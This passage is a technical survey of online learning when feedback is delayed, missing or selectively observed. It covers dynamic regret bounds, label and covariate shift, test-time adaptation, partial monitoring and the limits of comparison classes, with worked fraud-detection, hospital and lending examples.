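The main results on dynamic regret under delay come from Wan, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*. Their basic algorithm, delayed online gradient descent, does the following in each round:

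1. The learner plays its latest choice.
2. It collects whatever slopes arrive in this round. They may come from several earlier rounds, or there may be none.
3. For each slope, oldest first, it takes one gradient step from its current position.

The slopes in step 3 describe the loss at the point the learner chose back then, which it may have left since. The regret is at most

$$\frac{D^2 + D P_T}{\eta} \;+\; \eta\, G^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \;+\; G \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert u_t - u_{c_t} \rVert$$

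where $D$, $G$ and $\eta$ are the size of the allowed set, the steepest slope and the step size, as before. Here $m_t$ is the number of rounds whose outcomes are outstanding in round $t$, including round $t$ itself, and $c_t$ is the round that produced the $t$-th slope the learner used.

The middle term accounts for most of the harm from delay. While the learner waits for one outcome, it keeps updating on others, so the slope that arrives was measured at a weight from several steps earlier. If thirty slopes are all measured at the same old weight, and that weight was too low, the resulting steps will push the learner far past the right value. A smaller step size $\eta$ limits this overshoot, but drift calls for a larger one.

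The last term is zero if outcomes arrive in the order of their rounds, because then $c_t = t$. If they arrive out of order, the learner processes the rounds in a different order from the one in which the comparator moves, and the term can be as large as $2dGP_T$, where $d$ is the maximum delay.

Wan and colleagues count delay so that $d = 1$ means ordinary feedback at the end of the round. If $\bar d$ is the average delay, the $m_t$ add up to at most $\bar d T$. A step size chosen without knowing the path length gives regret of order $\sqrt{\bar d T}\,(1 + P_T)$ when outcomes arrive in order and $\sqrt{d T}\,(1 + P_T)$ in the worst case.

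Running several copies with different step sizes improves this, as it did for Ader. The copies' scores also arrive late, so Wan and colleagues weight the copies by whatever scores have arrived. All copies share the same slope, measured at the combined choice, so the method needs only one piece of feedback per round. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{\bar d T (1 + P_T)}$ when feedback arrives in order and $\sqrt{d T (1 + P_T)}$ when it doesn't. Wan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better order of regret in the worst case.

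### An hour, a day and a month

Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret per round, with constants set to one:

$$\sqrt{(1 + P_T)\,\frac{d}{T}}$$

The bound therefore depends on the delay as a share of the horizon, so busy services lose an advantage they had without delay. If a bank screens ten times as many payments per day and cardholders still take a month to complain, $d$ and $T$, counted in rounds, are both ten times larger and the bound stays the same.

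The table assumes a horizon of one year, $D = G = 1$ and a path length of 5, which is enough for the best choice to cross the whole allowed range five times. It also assumes that every outcome has the same delay and that rounds are much shorter than the delay.

| Delay | Average bound, constants set to one | Bound with the constants of the several-copies theorem | Worst-case regret no algorithm can avoid | Application |
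|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.004 | Cursor's edit predictor (roughly) |
| 1 day | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.02 | Day-ahead electricity demand forecasts |
| 30 days | 0.70 | 3.0 (vacuous) | 0.11 | Predicting hospital readmission within 30 days |

Cursor's release cycle of one and a half to two hours puts its figure in the second column between 0.03 and 0.04.

With constants included, the guarantee for a one-day delay is 0.55, which is worse than the 0.5 of a learner that ignores all feedback and keeps its weight at 0.5. If the path length is known, a single copy with the ideal step size has a guarantee of twice the figure in the second column, or about 0.26 for one day and 1.4 for 30 days. The 30-day guarantee is vacuous either way, but the true worst case could still be much better, because the lower bound is only 0.11.

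With this path length, if feedback can be delayed by more than 73 days (a fifth of the year), Wan and colleagues' lower bound implies that every algorithm has a worst-case average regret of at least 0.35.

As in the case without delay, a longer horizon barely lowers the bound under steady drift. The bound approaches about the square root of the distance the comparator travels during one delay. With a path length of 5 per year and a delay of 30 days, that distance is 0.41, so the bound approaches 0.64, only slightly below the 0.70 for the first year.

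These figures are for convex losses. *Delayed Feedback in Online Non-Convex Optimization* (Lara and Vega, 2025) extends the analysis to some losses that may have bumps, provided the slope still points broadly towards the minimum. Its bound grows with $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$. With hourly rounds, this raises the one-day figure from 0.13 to about 0.57, again with constants set to one.

### A few very late outcomes

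Whether the bound is useful can depend on whether it uses the average or the maximum delay. Suppose 99% of outcomes arrive after one day and 1% after 90 days. The average delay is 1.9 days, which gives a figure of 0.18 for the same year and path length. The maximum delay gives 1.2, which is vacuous. But outcomes with such uneven delays don't arrive in order, so Wan and colleagues' theorem doesn't give the 0.18 figure.

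*Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) removes the condition on order. Its bound depends on the total delay, and therefore on the average delay, whatever order the outcomes arrive in. "Parameter-free" means that the user doesn't need to know the path length or how far the comparator will stray. The set of choices can also be unlimited. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the leading term in the example is again 0.18. Another term, which depends on the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once, adds roughly 0.09.

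The method imposes a notional penalty on the learner for moving, which rises with the number of missing outcomes. The learner stores incoming slopes and moves only when their sum is large enough to justify the penalty. Opposing slopes cancel out, while a consistent trend soon triggers a move.

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for every unbroken stretch of rounds at once. Apart from smaller terms at the edges, the bound for a stretch depends only on the drift and delay within it. If a data pipeline fails in March and delays thousands of outcomes, the guarantee for June is largely unaffected.

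The same methods apply to *memory*, where the loss in one round also depends on earlier choices. For example, a shop's sales today may depend on the prices it charged last week. Qiu and colleagues find that a memory of $b$ rounds raises the bound in proportion to $b$, while a delay of the same length raises it only in proportion to $\sqrt{b}$. They also assume that the learner knows the memory lengths in advance and sees the full loss function after each round.

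*Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues, 2026) treats memory as a form of delay, because the full effect of a choice is known only once the last loss it influences has arrived. Until then, the algorithm uses predictions of the missing slopes. The regret bound is proportional to the accumulated prediction error, so it shrinks as the predictions improve, and it holds even if they are unreliable.

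But the predictions have to be very accurate for this method to beat one without predictions. For a delay of $m$ rounds, its bound has a factor of $(m+1)^{3/2}$, while Wan and colleagues' bound has a factor of $\sqrt{m+1}$. Ignoring constants, the typical prediction error must therefore be below $1/(m+1)$ of the steepest possible slope, or about 3% for a delay of 30 rounds.

### Delay without drift

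Late feedback is much less harmful when the environment is stable. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) compares stationary random data with arbitrary sequences of losses. In the stationary case, its algorithm keeps a queue of outcomes for each option, and an ordinary learning algorithm runs on these queues as if there were no delay. When the ordinary algorithm selects an option whose queue is empty, the system keeps choosing that option until an outcome for it arrives.

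This works because an old outcome of a stable option is as informative as a recent one. The delay adds regret only through extra trials of worse options during the wait. Suppose two options differ by 0.1 in average reward, and the system handles 1,000 requests a day with a 30-day delay. The delay adds at most 30,000 × 0.1 = 3,000 to the total regret, however long the system runs. That averages 0.008 per request over the first year and 0.0008 over ten years.

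For arbitrary losses, Joulani and colleagues rotate between several copies of the learner, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last choice before it chooses again. With a delay of 30 rounds, this takes 31 copies, and each learns from only a 31st of the data. If the algorithm's regret without delay is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the regret with delay is of order $\sqrt{31\,T}$, so the delay multiplies the regret instead of adding a fixed amount to it. With full feedback, no method can do fundamentally better, because an opponent can keep the loss unchanged for 31 rounds at a time and then switch, so that each block provides only one round's worth of new information.

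The distinction looks slightly different for bandits, where delay adds a separate term to the regret, but that term still grows with the horizon. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the optimal order for $K$ options with arbitrary losses as $\sqrt{KT}$ plus the square root of the total delay. The delay term may also be small compared with the regret caused by bandit feedback itself. For convex losses with $k$ parameters, *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) obtains the same delay term alongside a term of order $T^{3/4}\sqrt{k}$. Over a million rounds, the delay term is therefore the smaller of the two if the average delay is less than about $1{,}000\,k$ rounds.

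A deployed system may well have random outcomes whose distribution changes from time to time. Vernade and colleagues show that the cost of the delay then recurs after every change. With $S$ changes, a bandit learner that relies only on delayed rewards has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{K(S+1)T} + (S+1)\,d$$

up to a maximum of order $T$. In a stable year, a delay of 30 days contributes about 8% of the rounds to this expression. With five changes it contributes 49%.

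Proving an upper bound of that order may be harder than it looks. Vernade and colleagues thought in 2020 that such a bound would be straightforward to prove for existing change-detecting algorithms, but *Delayed Bandits* (2023) reported that no algorithm had a bound on tracking regret under delayed bandit feedback.

### Early signals

An informative signal often arrives long before the final outcome. For example, a customer may download a book today but take a month to read it, or never read it. Vernade and colleagues use such signals to handle delay and drift separately. They assume that the probability of each signal after each action can change abruptly, but that the relationship between the signal and the final reward stays fixed. In the book example, fewer people may download a book when it goes out of fashion, but those who do are assumed to be as likely to read it as before.

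The algorithm estimates the chance of each signal from a window of recent rounds. It estimates the average reward after each signal from every reward received so far, because old rewards remain valid. The delay therefore adds about $d$ rounds of regret per signal once, rather than after every change.

The method was tested in simulations with four options, three signals, 8,000 rounds and three changes, at delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. It had lower regret than two standard bandit algorithms that ignore signals, whose regret grew linearly. At long delays, even an algorithm given the time of every change had linear regret if it ignored the signals.

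The fixed link is a strong assumption. It also requires the action to affect the reward only through the signal. A misleading advertisement violates this by attracting people who click and then don't buy. A company that simply maximizes clicks has the same problem, and Vernade and colleagues say the web industry typically does this.

To test how much a violation matters, they made the signal pure noise in some rounds and let the reward depend directly on the action. In a stable environment with two options, the method still worked when this happened in 10% of rounds. It failed at 30%, with the direct rewards arranged so that the signals favoured the wrong option, while an ordinary bandit algorithm found the right one. With delay and drift added, the method still learned reasonably fast at 30%, but none of the methods tested solved the problem at 50%.

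A bank could use replies to a text message asking "Was this you?" as an early signal of fraud. If thieves learned to intercept the messages, the replies would no longer be a reliable sign of fraud. The bank would learn this only from the disputes, which arrive after the full delay.

### Outcomes that have not arrived yet

A missing outcome can also be mistaken for a negative one. In advertising, a click gets a positive label when it leads to a purchase, called a conversion, but no event marks a customer's decision not to buy. Lara and Vega similarly note that one can infer a negative for an unclicked advertisement only after waiting long enough.

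Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a purchase, and 30% of those purchases happen within a day. Of 1,000 clicks, 600 are months old and 400 are from yesterday. On average, the old clicks will have led to 60 purchases so far and the new ones to 12. Counting the remaining clicks as failures gives a conversion rate of 7.2% instead of 10%. The error is largest for new advertisements, since all their clicks are recent. A new advertisement that converts 10% of clicks would show a rate of 3% after its first day and rank below an established one that converts 5%.

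A model of the delay can correct this by allowing for the possibility that a customer who clicked but hasn't bought anything will still buy. In the simplest version, each of yesterday's clicks counts as 0.3 of a click, because only 30% of the purchases from those clicks should have appeared by now. The 1,000 clicks then count as 720, and the 72 purchases give the correct rate of 10%. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023) describes a bandit method of this kind, built on Chapelle's work on display advertising. The method assumes that the distribution of delays is known and has a finite average.

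In a changing environment, the distribution of delays can drift as well. If 5% of last week's clicks have led to a purchase so far, the true rate could be 10% if half of the eventual purchases have been made, or 20% if only a quarter have. These cases look the same in recent data. If customers start to postpone purchases until a sale, estimates based on the old delays will show a fall in demand, and the learner will adapt to it even though demand hasn't changed.

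Late feedback biases a fraud filter toward missing new tactics. Payments that nobody has disputed yet look honest, and the newest tactic has had the least time to generate disputes, so a filter that retrains every night on all recent payments will learn to treat that tactic as harmless. (A blocked payment never generates a dispute.) The bank can avoid the false labels by leaving each payment out of the training data until its dispute period ends, but then even frauds that customers report within an hour are left out until the period ends.

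## What happens when feedback never comes?

Other cases besides blocked payments also never get an outcome. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sensors that identify wild animals. The mix of species varies with place and season, but it is hard to get people to identify the animals quickly enough. The learner sees inputs without *labels*, the machine-learning term for correct answers.

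### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose small petrol-station purchases make up 10% of a bank's payments. In world A they are all innocent, while in world B card thieves make all of them to test stolen numbers. The worlds are otherwise identical, and the bank never learns which payments were fraudulent. Its filter receives the same inputs in both worlds, so on average it flags the same fraction $a$ of these purchases. It is wrong about a fraction $a$ of them in world A and $1-a$ in world B. These fractions add up to 1, so in at least one world the filter is wrong about at least half of the purchases, or at least 5% of all payments. In each world some other filter would get them all right. If the comparison class contains both of these filters, the learner's regret in one of the worlds is at least $0.05\,T$.

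If the correct answers in two worlds differ on a fraction $q$ of the inputs, every algorithm without labels has regret of at least $qT/2$ in one of them. Neither world changes over the $T$ rounds, so drift doesn't cause this regret. With labels, the bank could work out which world it is in from a few disputes.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the same argument to prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one with a guaranteed probability. More unlabelled data describe the inputs more precisely but can't show which labelling is true. A guarantee without labels therefore needs an assumption that rules out one of the labellings in advance, usually that the drift is all label shift or that it is all covariate shift.

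### When only the class frequencies change

Suppose a hospital screens arriving patients for an infection with a model that looks at their symptoms. When the hospital still gave everyone a laboratory test, it found that the model flagged 90% of infected patients and 20% of the others. It has since stopped testing, and the model now flags 34% of patients. If infected patients have the same symptoms as before, their share $s$ satisfies

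$$0.9\,s + 0.2\,(1-s) = 0.34$$

so 20% of patients are infected. With more classes, the learner solves a system of such equations. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) describes the standard method. The learner measures on old labelled data how often the model predicts each class for each true class, which gives a table called the confusion matrix, and inverts it. This doesn't work if the model flags infected and healthy patients equally often. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states the general requirement that the input distributions of the classes be linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted combination of the others.

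Now suppose a new variant has lowered the hit rate to 70%. The equation becomes $0.7\,s + 0.2\,(1-s) = 0.34$, so the true share is 28%, but the hospital still calculates 20%.

Looking more closely at the symptoms may not help. If two sevenths of infected patients now have the same symptoms as uninfected ones, the hit rate is $\tfrac{5}{7} \times 90\% + \tfrac{2}{7} \times 20\% = 70\%$. Of all patients, 20% then look infected in the old way and 80% look uninfected. The proportions would be the same if the variant didn't exist and 20% of patients were infected, so the two situations can't be distinguished from unlabelled data.

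As long as the assumption holds, this month's infected patients are as hard to classify as the infected patients in the old data. Bai and colleagues use this to calculate losses without new labels. For example, a model that misses 10% of the infected and wrongly flags 20% of the others has an error rate of $0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 18\%$ when 20% of patients are infected. The learner can estimate any model's current loss and its slope this way, and so can use gradient descent.

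The estimates are noisy. With one patient per round, the equation gives an infected share of 114% when the model flags the patient and −29% when it doesn't. These average out to 20%, but negative shares can make the estimated loss non-convex. Bai and colleagues prove a bound that requires only the true average loss to be convex, but it holds only for expected regret.

Like Ader, their algorithm, ATLAS, runs copies of a learner with different step sizes. Its regret is of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the same order as for Besbes and colleagues' restarts, but here $V_T$ is the total change in the class frequencies, and the algorithm doesn't need it as an input.

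Because of its constants, the bound can be almost vacuous even after thousands of patients. Suppose five waves of infection each raise the infected share by 10 points and then recede, so that $V_T = 2$. If the losses, the slopes and the size of the allowed set are at most 1, the bound for a single copy with the ideal step size is 0.97 per round after 10,000 patients. With the same total change, it is 0.21 after a million patients.

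The method did much better in experiments. Bai and colleagues simulated label shift on six standard image and text datasets, with ten unlabelled examples in each of 10,000 rounds. When the class frequencies switched abruptly at random, ATLAS reduced the error rate from 20.8% to 15.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 14.1% to 7.0% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Most of the gain came from estimating the class frequencies at all, since a single copy with a step size suited to static regret reached 15.9% and 7.3%. ATLAS and a variant that exploits recurring patterns also had the lowest errors in recognising how phone owners were moving from real sensor data.

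Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, adjust the model's output instead of changing the model, so they don't need convex losses. Suppose 10% of patients in the training data were infected, and the model gives a new patient a 30% probability of infection. If 20% of patients are infected now, the learner multiplies this probability by 0.2/0.1 and the probability of no infection by 0.8/0.9. Rescaling the two results to add up to 1 gives the patient a 49% probability of infection.

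The learner then only has to track the class frequencies. Baby and colleagues average the noisy estimates over recent rounds, going back further when the frequencies have been stable. The total squared error is of order $T^{1/3}V_T^{2/3}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the errors is then at most of order $\sqrt{T \cdot T^{1/3}V_T^{2/3}}$, which again gives regret of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The model can be a neural network or a random forest, but regret is measured against the same model adjusted with the true frequencies.

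In experiments with 1,000 rounds and less labelled data reserved for adaptation, the method was often 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. On CIFAR-10 with abrupt switches, its error rate was 10%, compared with 13% for ATLAS and 16% without adaptation. Adjusting with the true frequencies would have given 5.4%, so estimation error still prevented much of the possible improvement.

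An error in the confusion matrix doesn't average out over time. With $N$ labelled examples the error is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and Baby and colleagues keep its effect small by limiting the horizon to order $\sqrt{N}$, which is a few hundred rounds for 50,000 examples. Beyond that horizon the effect would be modest, roughly 0.004 per round before constants. The new variant causes a much larger error, because it puts the estimated share off by 8 points in every round, and further data doesn't correct this.

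Later work has improved both methods and relaxed the assumption. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) also updates the model's internal representation of the inputs, using training tasks that need no labels. It reports that this roughly doubles the accuracy gain of the earlier methods. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) reduces the computation needed for updates on streaming data. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows, for example, the frequency of a disease to change differently in each age group, but the symptoms at a given age must stay the same, so it would not cover a variant that changes them. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) combines the predictions of learners trained on data from different past periods, but leaves learning from limited feedback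 to future work.

### When only the inputs change

Under covariate shift, old labels remain correct but cover the wrong mix of inputs. Suppose 5% of a bank's labelled payments came from abroad, but 20% of its current payments do. The bank can correct for this by giving each old foreign payment a weight of 4 in training and each old domestic payment a weight of 0.84. This weight is called the *density ratio*, the probability of an input now divided by its probability in the training data.

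*Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends this to a continuous stream. Its algorithm learns to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a payment an 80% probability of being new, the density ratio is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The payment's date gives the correct answer in this auxiliary task, and the bank always knows the date, so the learner has full feedback. Like Ader, the algorithm combines several copies of the learner, which here differ in how much history they use.

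The average excess loss of the resulting predictor is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \left(\frac{V_T}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled examples and $V_T$ is the total change in the input distribution. With 10,000 labelled examples, 10,000 rounds and $V_T = 2$, which is enough to replace the original inputs entirely, the terms are 0.01 and 0.058 before constants and logarithms. Zhang and colleagues also give evidence that receiving the label after every prediction would hardly improve this rate. That is only because they have already assumed that the relation between input and answer stays fixed. A bank that makes this assumption about petrol-station purchases has decided that it lives in world A.

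The density ratio also has to be bounded. If the bank had no foreign customers before launch, the ratio for foreign payments is infinite, because there are no old examples to reweight. Large finite ratios loosen the bound, because one factor in it grows roughly in proportion to the largest ratio. The theorem also requires the true ratio to have a particular mathematical form, which makes the auxiliary task convex.

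The method had a lower error rate than the original model on each of four benchmarks with abrupt switches and five unlabelled examples per round. It reduced the error rate from 11.7% to 3.9% on a small medical dataset and by 1 to 2.5 percentage points on the others. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on American yearbook photographs from before 1945 and tested it on later ones in chronological order. A version of the method that used the whole history did well at first but got worse after about 400 rounds. The full method had the lowest error rate of those tested.

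*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) reports that unbounded ratios are common. In its simulations, the uncorrected model sometimes beat the reweighted one even when the reweighting used the true ratios. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) proves guarantees for a method that handles unbounded ratios by cutting off extreme estimates, but the guarantees cover a single shift rather than continuous drift.

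### Test-time adaptation

Many methods for neural networks don't specify what stays fixed. In *test-time adaptation*, a model updates itself on unlabelled inputs by reducing a substitute for the true loss. Tent, a well-known method, uses the uncertainty of the model's predictions as the substitute, so it adjusts the model to be more confident. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses when such updates can work.

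If $g$ is the slope of the true loss and $h$ the slope of the substitute, they assume that

$$h \cdot g \;\ge\; \alpha \lVert g \rVert^2 - \zeta$$

for all models near the original one. A large $\alpha$ means that improving the substitute strongly improves the true loss as well, and $\zeta$ allows for some disagreement between them.

Their measure of speed is *recovery complexity*, the number of batches after a shift until the model's excess loss stays below a target $\epsilon$ with high probability. For simple gradient descent and sufficiently small $\zeta$, this is at most of order

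$$\frac{C}{B\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon}$$

up to a logarithmic factor, where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ grows with the correlation between successive inputs. With batches of 10, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and independent inputs ($C = 1$), recovery takes about 200 batches before constants. Correlated inputs, such as successive frames of a video, contain less information, and a moderate correlation can raise $C$ to 5 and the recovery time to 1,000 batches. When $\zeta$ is zero, no method that sees only noisy slopes of the substitute can do better than this order, apart from the logarithm.

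Zhou and colleagues bound dynamic regret by counting the rounds that the model spends recovering. Suppose there are 50 shifts in 100,000 batches, each recovery takes 200 batches, and the recovered model still misses its target 5% of the time. The model then misses the target in at most about 15% of rounds. If the excess loss never exceeds 1 and the target is 0.1, the average regret is at most $0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25$. The theorem requires the target to exceed an amount proportional to the largest shift between two batches. Unless the shifts become smaller over time, the regret bound is therefore linear in $T$.

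Even this bound uses a lenient benchmark, the nearby model that minimises the substitute loss. At that minimum $h$ is zero, so the assumption still allows $\lVert g \rVert^2$ to be as large as $\zeta/\alpha$. The true loss can exceed its lowest nearby value by up to $\zeta/(2\alpha\mu)$, where $\mu$ measures how steeply the true loss rises away from its minimum. The regret doesn't include this bias, and more adaptation can't remove it because adaptation moves the model towards the minimum of the substitute loss.

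Zhou and colleagues go further and claim that no algorithm can guarantee recovery if $\zeta$ is too large for the target. Their theorems don't seem to establish this. They show that gradient descent recovers if $\zeta$ is small enough, and the lower bound on recovery time weakens as $\zeta$ grows.

In the experiments, Tent improved accuracy on all 15 types of image corruption in each of three standard benchmarks. When successive images were strongly correlated, the measured alignment became negative and Tent collapsed. An operator without labels can't use the alignment as a warning, because measuring it requires the slope of the true loss, which depends on labels.

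### Outcomes that exist only for some decisions

A lender must approve a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. This problem, called *selective labels*, also affects the bank's blocked payments.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default costs it 9, so lending is profitable if fewer than 10% of borrowers default. The lender refuses a certain group of applicants because 20% of them used to default. If their default rate falls to 5%, each loan would earn 0.5 units on average, but the lender learns only from loans it approves, so it doesn't see the change and keeps refusing them. Over 10,000 applicants, it forgoes 5,000 units. If it were instead approving a group that had become riskier, it would soon see defaults and could correct the mistake.

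Old decisions also distort the training data. If loan officers turned away applicants who seemed evasive but didn't record this, the approved applicants were safer than refused ones with the same paperwork. A model trained on the approved loans will underestimate the risk of the refused applicants. Reweighting by density ratios doesn't help, because the relation between the recorded details and repayment differs between approved and refused applicants.

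Making some decisions at random remedies both problems. For example, the bank could let through a random 1% of the payments that its filter would block. If 60 out of 100 of these turn out to be fraudulent, the bank can estimate that about 60% of all blocked payments are, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. It can also train the filter on these payments, counting each one 100 times so that it also represents the 99 that the bank blocked. This weighting can't make up for missing outcomes if a type of payment has no chance of getting through.

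About 40 trial loans would usually be enough for the lender to tell a default rate of 5% from one of 20%. If the rate is still 20%, the lender loses about 40 units on average, which is little compared with the 5,000 at stake. But the lender has to repeat the trial for as long as the rate might change, and each result arrives only after the borrowers have had time to default.

### What labels cost

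*Partial monitoring* is the general theory of learners whose feedback may or may not reveal their losses. Full and bandit feedback are special cases. Apart from trivial problems in which a learner can avoid regret altogether, problems with finitely many options and outcomes have only three possible growth rates for worst-case static regret, if we ignore logarithmic factors.

| What reveals the difference between competing options | Example | Order of regret | Average over a million rounds, constants set to one |
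|---|---|---|---|
| The competing options themselves | Approving or refusing loans to one group | $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.001 |
| Only some other, costly option | Paying for a laboratory test | $T^{2/3}$ | 0.01 |
| Nothing | A stream that nobody ever checks | $T$ | Doesn't fall with $T$ |

Loans fall into the first row because approving one teaches the lender something and could plausibly be the best decision. Trial loans cost almost nothing if lending to the group nearly breaks even, and if it is very unprofitable, the lender needs only a few trials to find out.

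A laboratory test costs the same however close the competing models are. Suppose it costs 1 unit, as much as the worst mistake, and the hospital tests $m$ of $T$ patients. It can then estimate the losses with an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so its total cost is roughly

$$m + \frac{T}{\sqrt{m}}$$

This is lowest at $m = (T/2)^{2/3}$, where it is of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million patients, the hospital would test about 6,300 of them, or 0.6%, and the average loss per patient from tests and mistakes combined would be about 0.019.

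If the environment changes $S$ times and the learner starts again after each change, it has to solve $S+1$ shorter problems. When these are equally long, the order of regret rises to $\sqrt{(S+1)T}$ in the first row and $(S+1)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in the second. With nine changes, the hospital needs a little over twice as many tests in total as with none. This assumes that the hospital knows when the changes happen. If it doesn't, it has to keep testing during stable periods too, because it can't detect a change without testing.

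The same kind of rough calculation shows how much average regret rises under steady drift when the hospital has to pay for tests. If the losses change by $v$ per round and labels are free in every round, average regret is of order $v^{1/3}$, the rate of Besbes and colleagues. If a test costs as much as the worst mistake, average regret is of order $v^{1/4}$. For $v = 0.0001$, it rises from 0.046 to 0.1, and the hospital would have to test about one patient in ten.

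The hospital needs fewer tests if it uses them to check the label-shift assumption and keeps estimating the infected share from the unlabelled stream. Suppose it tests 100 patients whom the model didn't flag. About 3 of them should be infected if the hit rate is still 90%, and about 13 if the new variant has lowered it to 70%.

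## What if no model in the comparison class behaves well?

Suppose the bank learns the truth about every payment immediately, so that neither late nor missing feedback gets in the way. Its filter can still have low regret and perform badly. Rearranging the definition of regret gives

$$\text{learner's total loss} = \text{comparator's total loss} + \text{regret}$$

The theorems bound only the regret. The comparator's loss depends on which models the bank put in the class and on what the fraudsters do, and it can grow in proportion to $T$.

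### Two detectors and a new tactic

Suppose a bank has two fraud detectors and screens 10,000 payments. For the first 5,000, each detector is wrong about 10% of payments. Then fraudsters adopt a tactic that neither detector recognises, and both error rates jump to 40%. If the detectors fail on the same payments, every way of switching between them makes 2,500 errors, 500 before the change and 2,000 after. A learner with a regret of 300 relative to that total makes 2,800. A third model, which the bank doesn't have, would have stayed at 10% and made 1,000.

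A regret of 300 is within the guarantee. In *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) give a bound for fixed share with explicit constants. For losses between 0 and 1, $N$ experts and $S$ switches, the regret with the best settings is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\left((S+1)\ln N + T\,h\!\left(\frac{S+1}{T}\right)\right)}$$

where $h(x) = -x\ln x - (1-x)\ln(1-x)$. With two experts and one switch, this comes to about 320. The learner has kept its guarantee, but it makes nearly three times as many errors as the missing model would have made. If the bank monitored only regret, it would see an average of 0.03 per payment and no sign of trouble.

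Allowing the comparator more switches makes the benchmark look more demanding, but here it only weakens the guarantee:

| Switches allowed | Comparator's errors | Bound on regret | Guaranteed limit on the learner's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 320 | 2,820 |
| 9 | 2,500 | 656 | 3,156 |
| 99 | 2,500 | 1,774 | 4,274 |

The comparator would make fewer errors if the detectors failed on different payments. Suppose they fail independently. Both are then wrong on 1% of payments before the shift and 16% after it, so a sequence that always picks the right detector when there is one makes only about 850 errors. But it has to switch about 1,650 times, which raises the regret bound to about 5,300 and the guaranteed limit to 6,150. As with the coin-tossing fraudsters, no learner can follow such a sequence if nothing predicts which detector will fail next.

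Control theorists have a guarantee that doesn't use a comparison class. *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (2022) contrasts regret with the *competitive ratio*, which compares a controller's cost with that of the best possible sequence of control inputs. This is a stronger benchmark, but the guarantee only limits the cost to some multiple of the optimum. That can be useful for a machine that burns fuel even under perfect control. In the fraud example, the best possible sequence of decisions makes no errors, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the learner would have to make no errors either, which no learner can guarantee.

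### The price of a larger class

The bank could instead add more detectors. Against the best single expert, the bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reduces to $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$, which grows very slowly with the number of experts. For 10,000 rounds:

| Number of experts $N$ | Bound on regret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 107 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 186 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 263 | 0.026 |

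If the missing model were one of a million experts, the learner would make at most 1,000 + 263 = 1,263 errors, less than half of the 2,800 it makes with two experts. If all million detectors failed on the new tactic, the limit would be 2,763. The regret bound is therefore hardly an obstacle to a larger class, but the bank has no useful detector to add, because nobody has built one for a tactic that hasn't been seen yet.

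Adding a model late still helps, as it did when forecasters of French electricity demand added experts during the lockdown. Suppose the bank needs 1,000 payments after the shift to build a detector with a 10% error rate. A comparator that switches to the new detector once it is ready makes 500 errors before the shift, 400 while the bank builds the detector, and 400 afterwards, for a total of 1,300. The bank can include a third expert from the start, using a copy of an old detector until the new one is ready. With three experts and one switch, fixed share makes at most 326 more errors than the comparator, or 1,626 in total.

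The other difficulty is computation. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, point out that the standard expert algorithms have low regret but their running time is proportional to $N$, which is often exponentially large. If the bank has 40 yes-or-no rules and treats every subset of them as a separate filter, there are about 1.1 trillion filters. The regret bound is still only 372 for 10,000 payments, but the learner would have to maintain a weight for every filter.

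Ordinary training, which searches for the best filter on past data without listing them all, does not avoid the computational problem in general. Hazan and Koren assume a procedure that instantly finds the best expert for any set of past rounds. They prove that even then the total running time must grow like $\sqrt{N}$ in general, which is about a million steps for 40 rules and $10^{15}$ for 100. Their algorithm achieves this order, but its bound on average regret is of order $N^{1/4}/\sqrt{T}$. For 40 rules and 10,000 payments the bound is about 10, which is too large to guarantee anything, and it falls to 0.1 only after about 100 million payments. Structure such as convexity removes the problem, which is why gradient descent can compete with infinitely many parameter settings with little computation.

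### Infinitely many models

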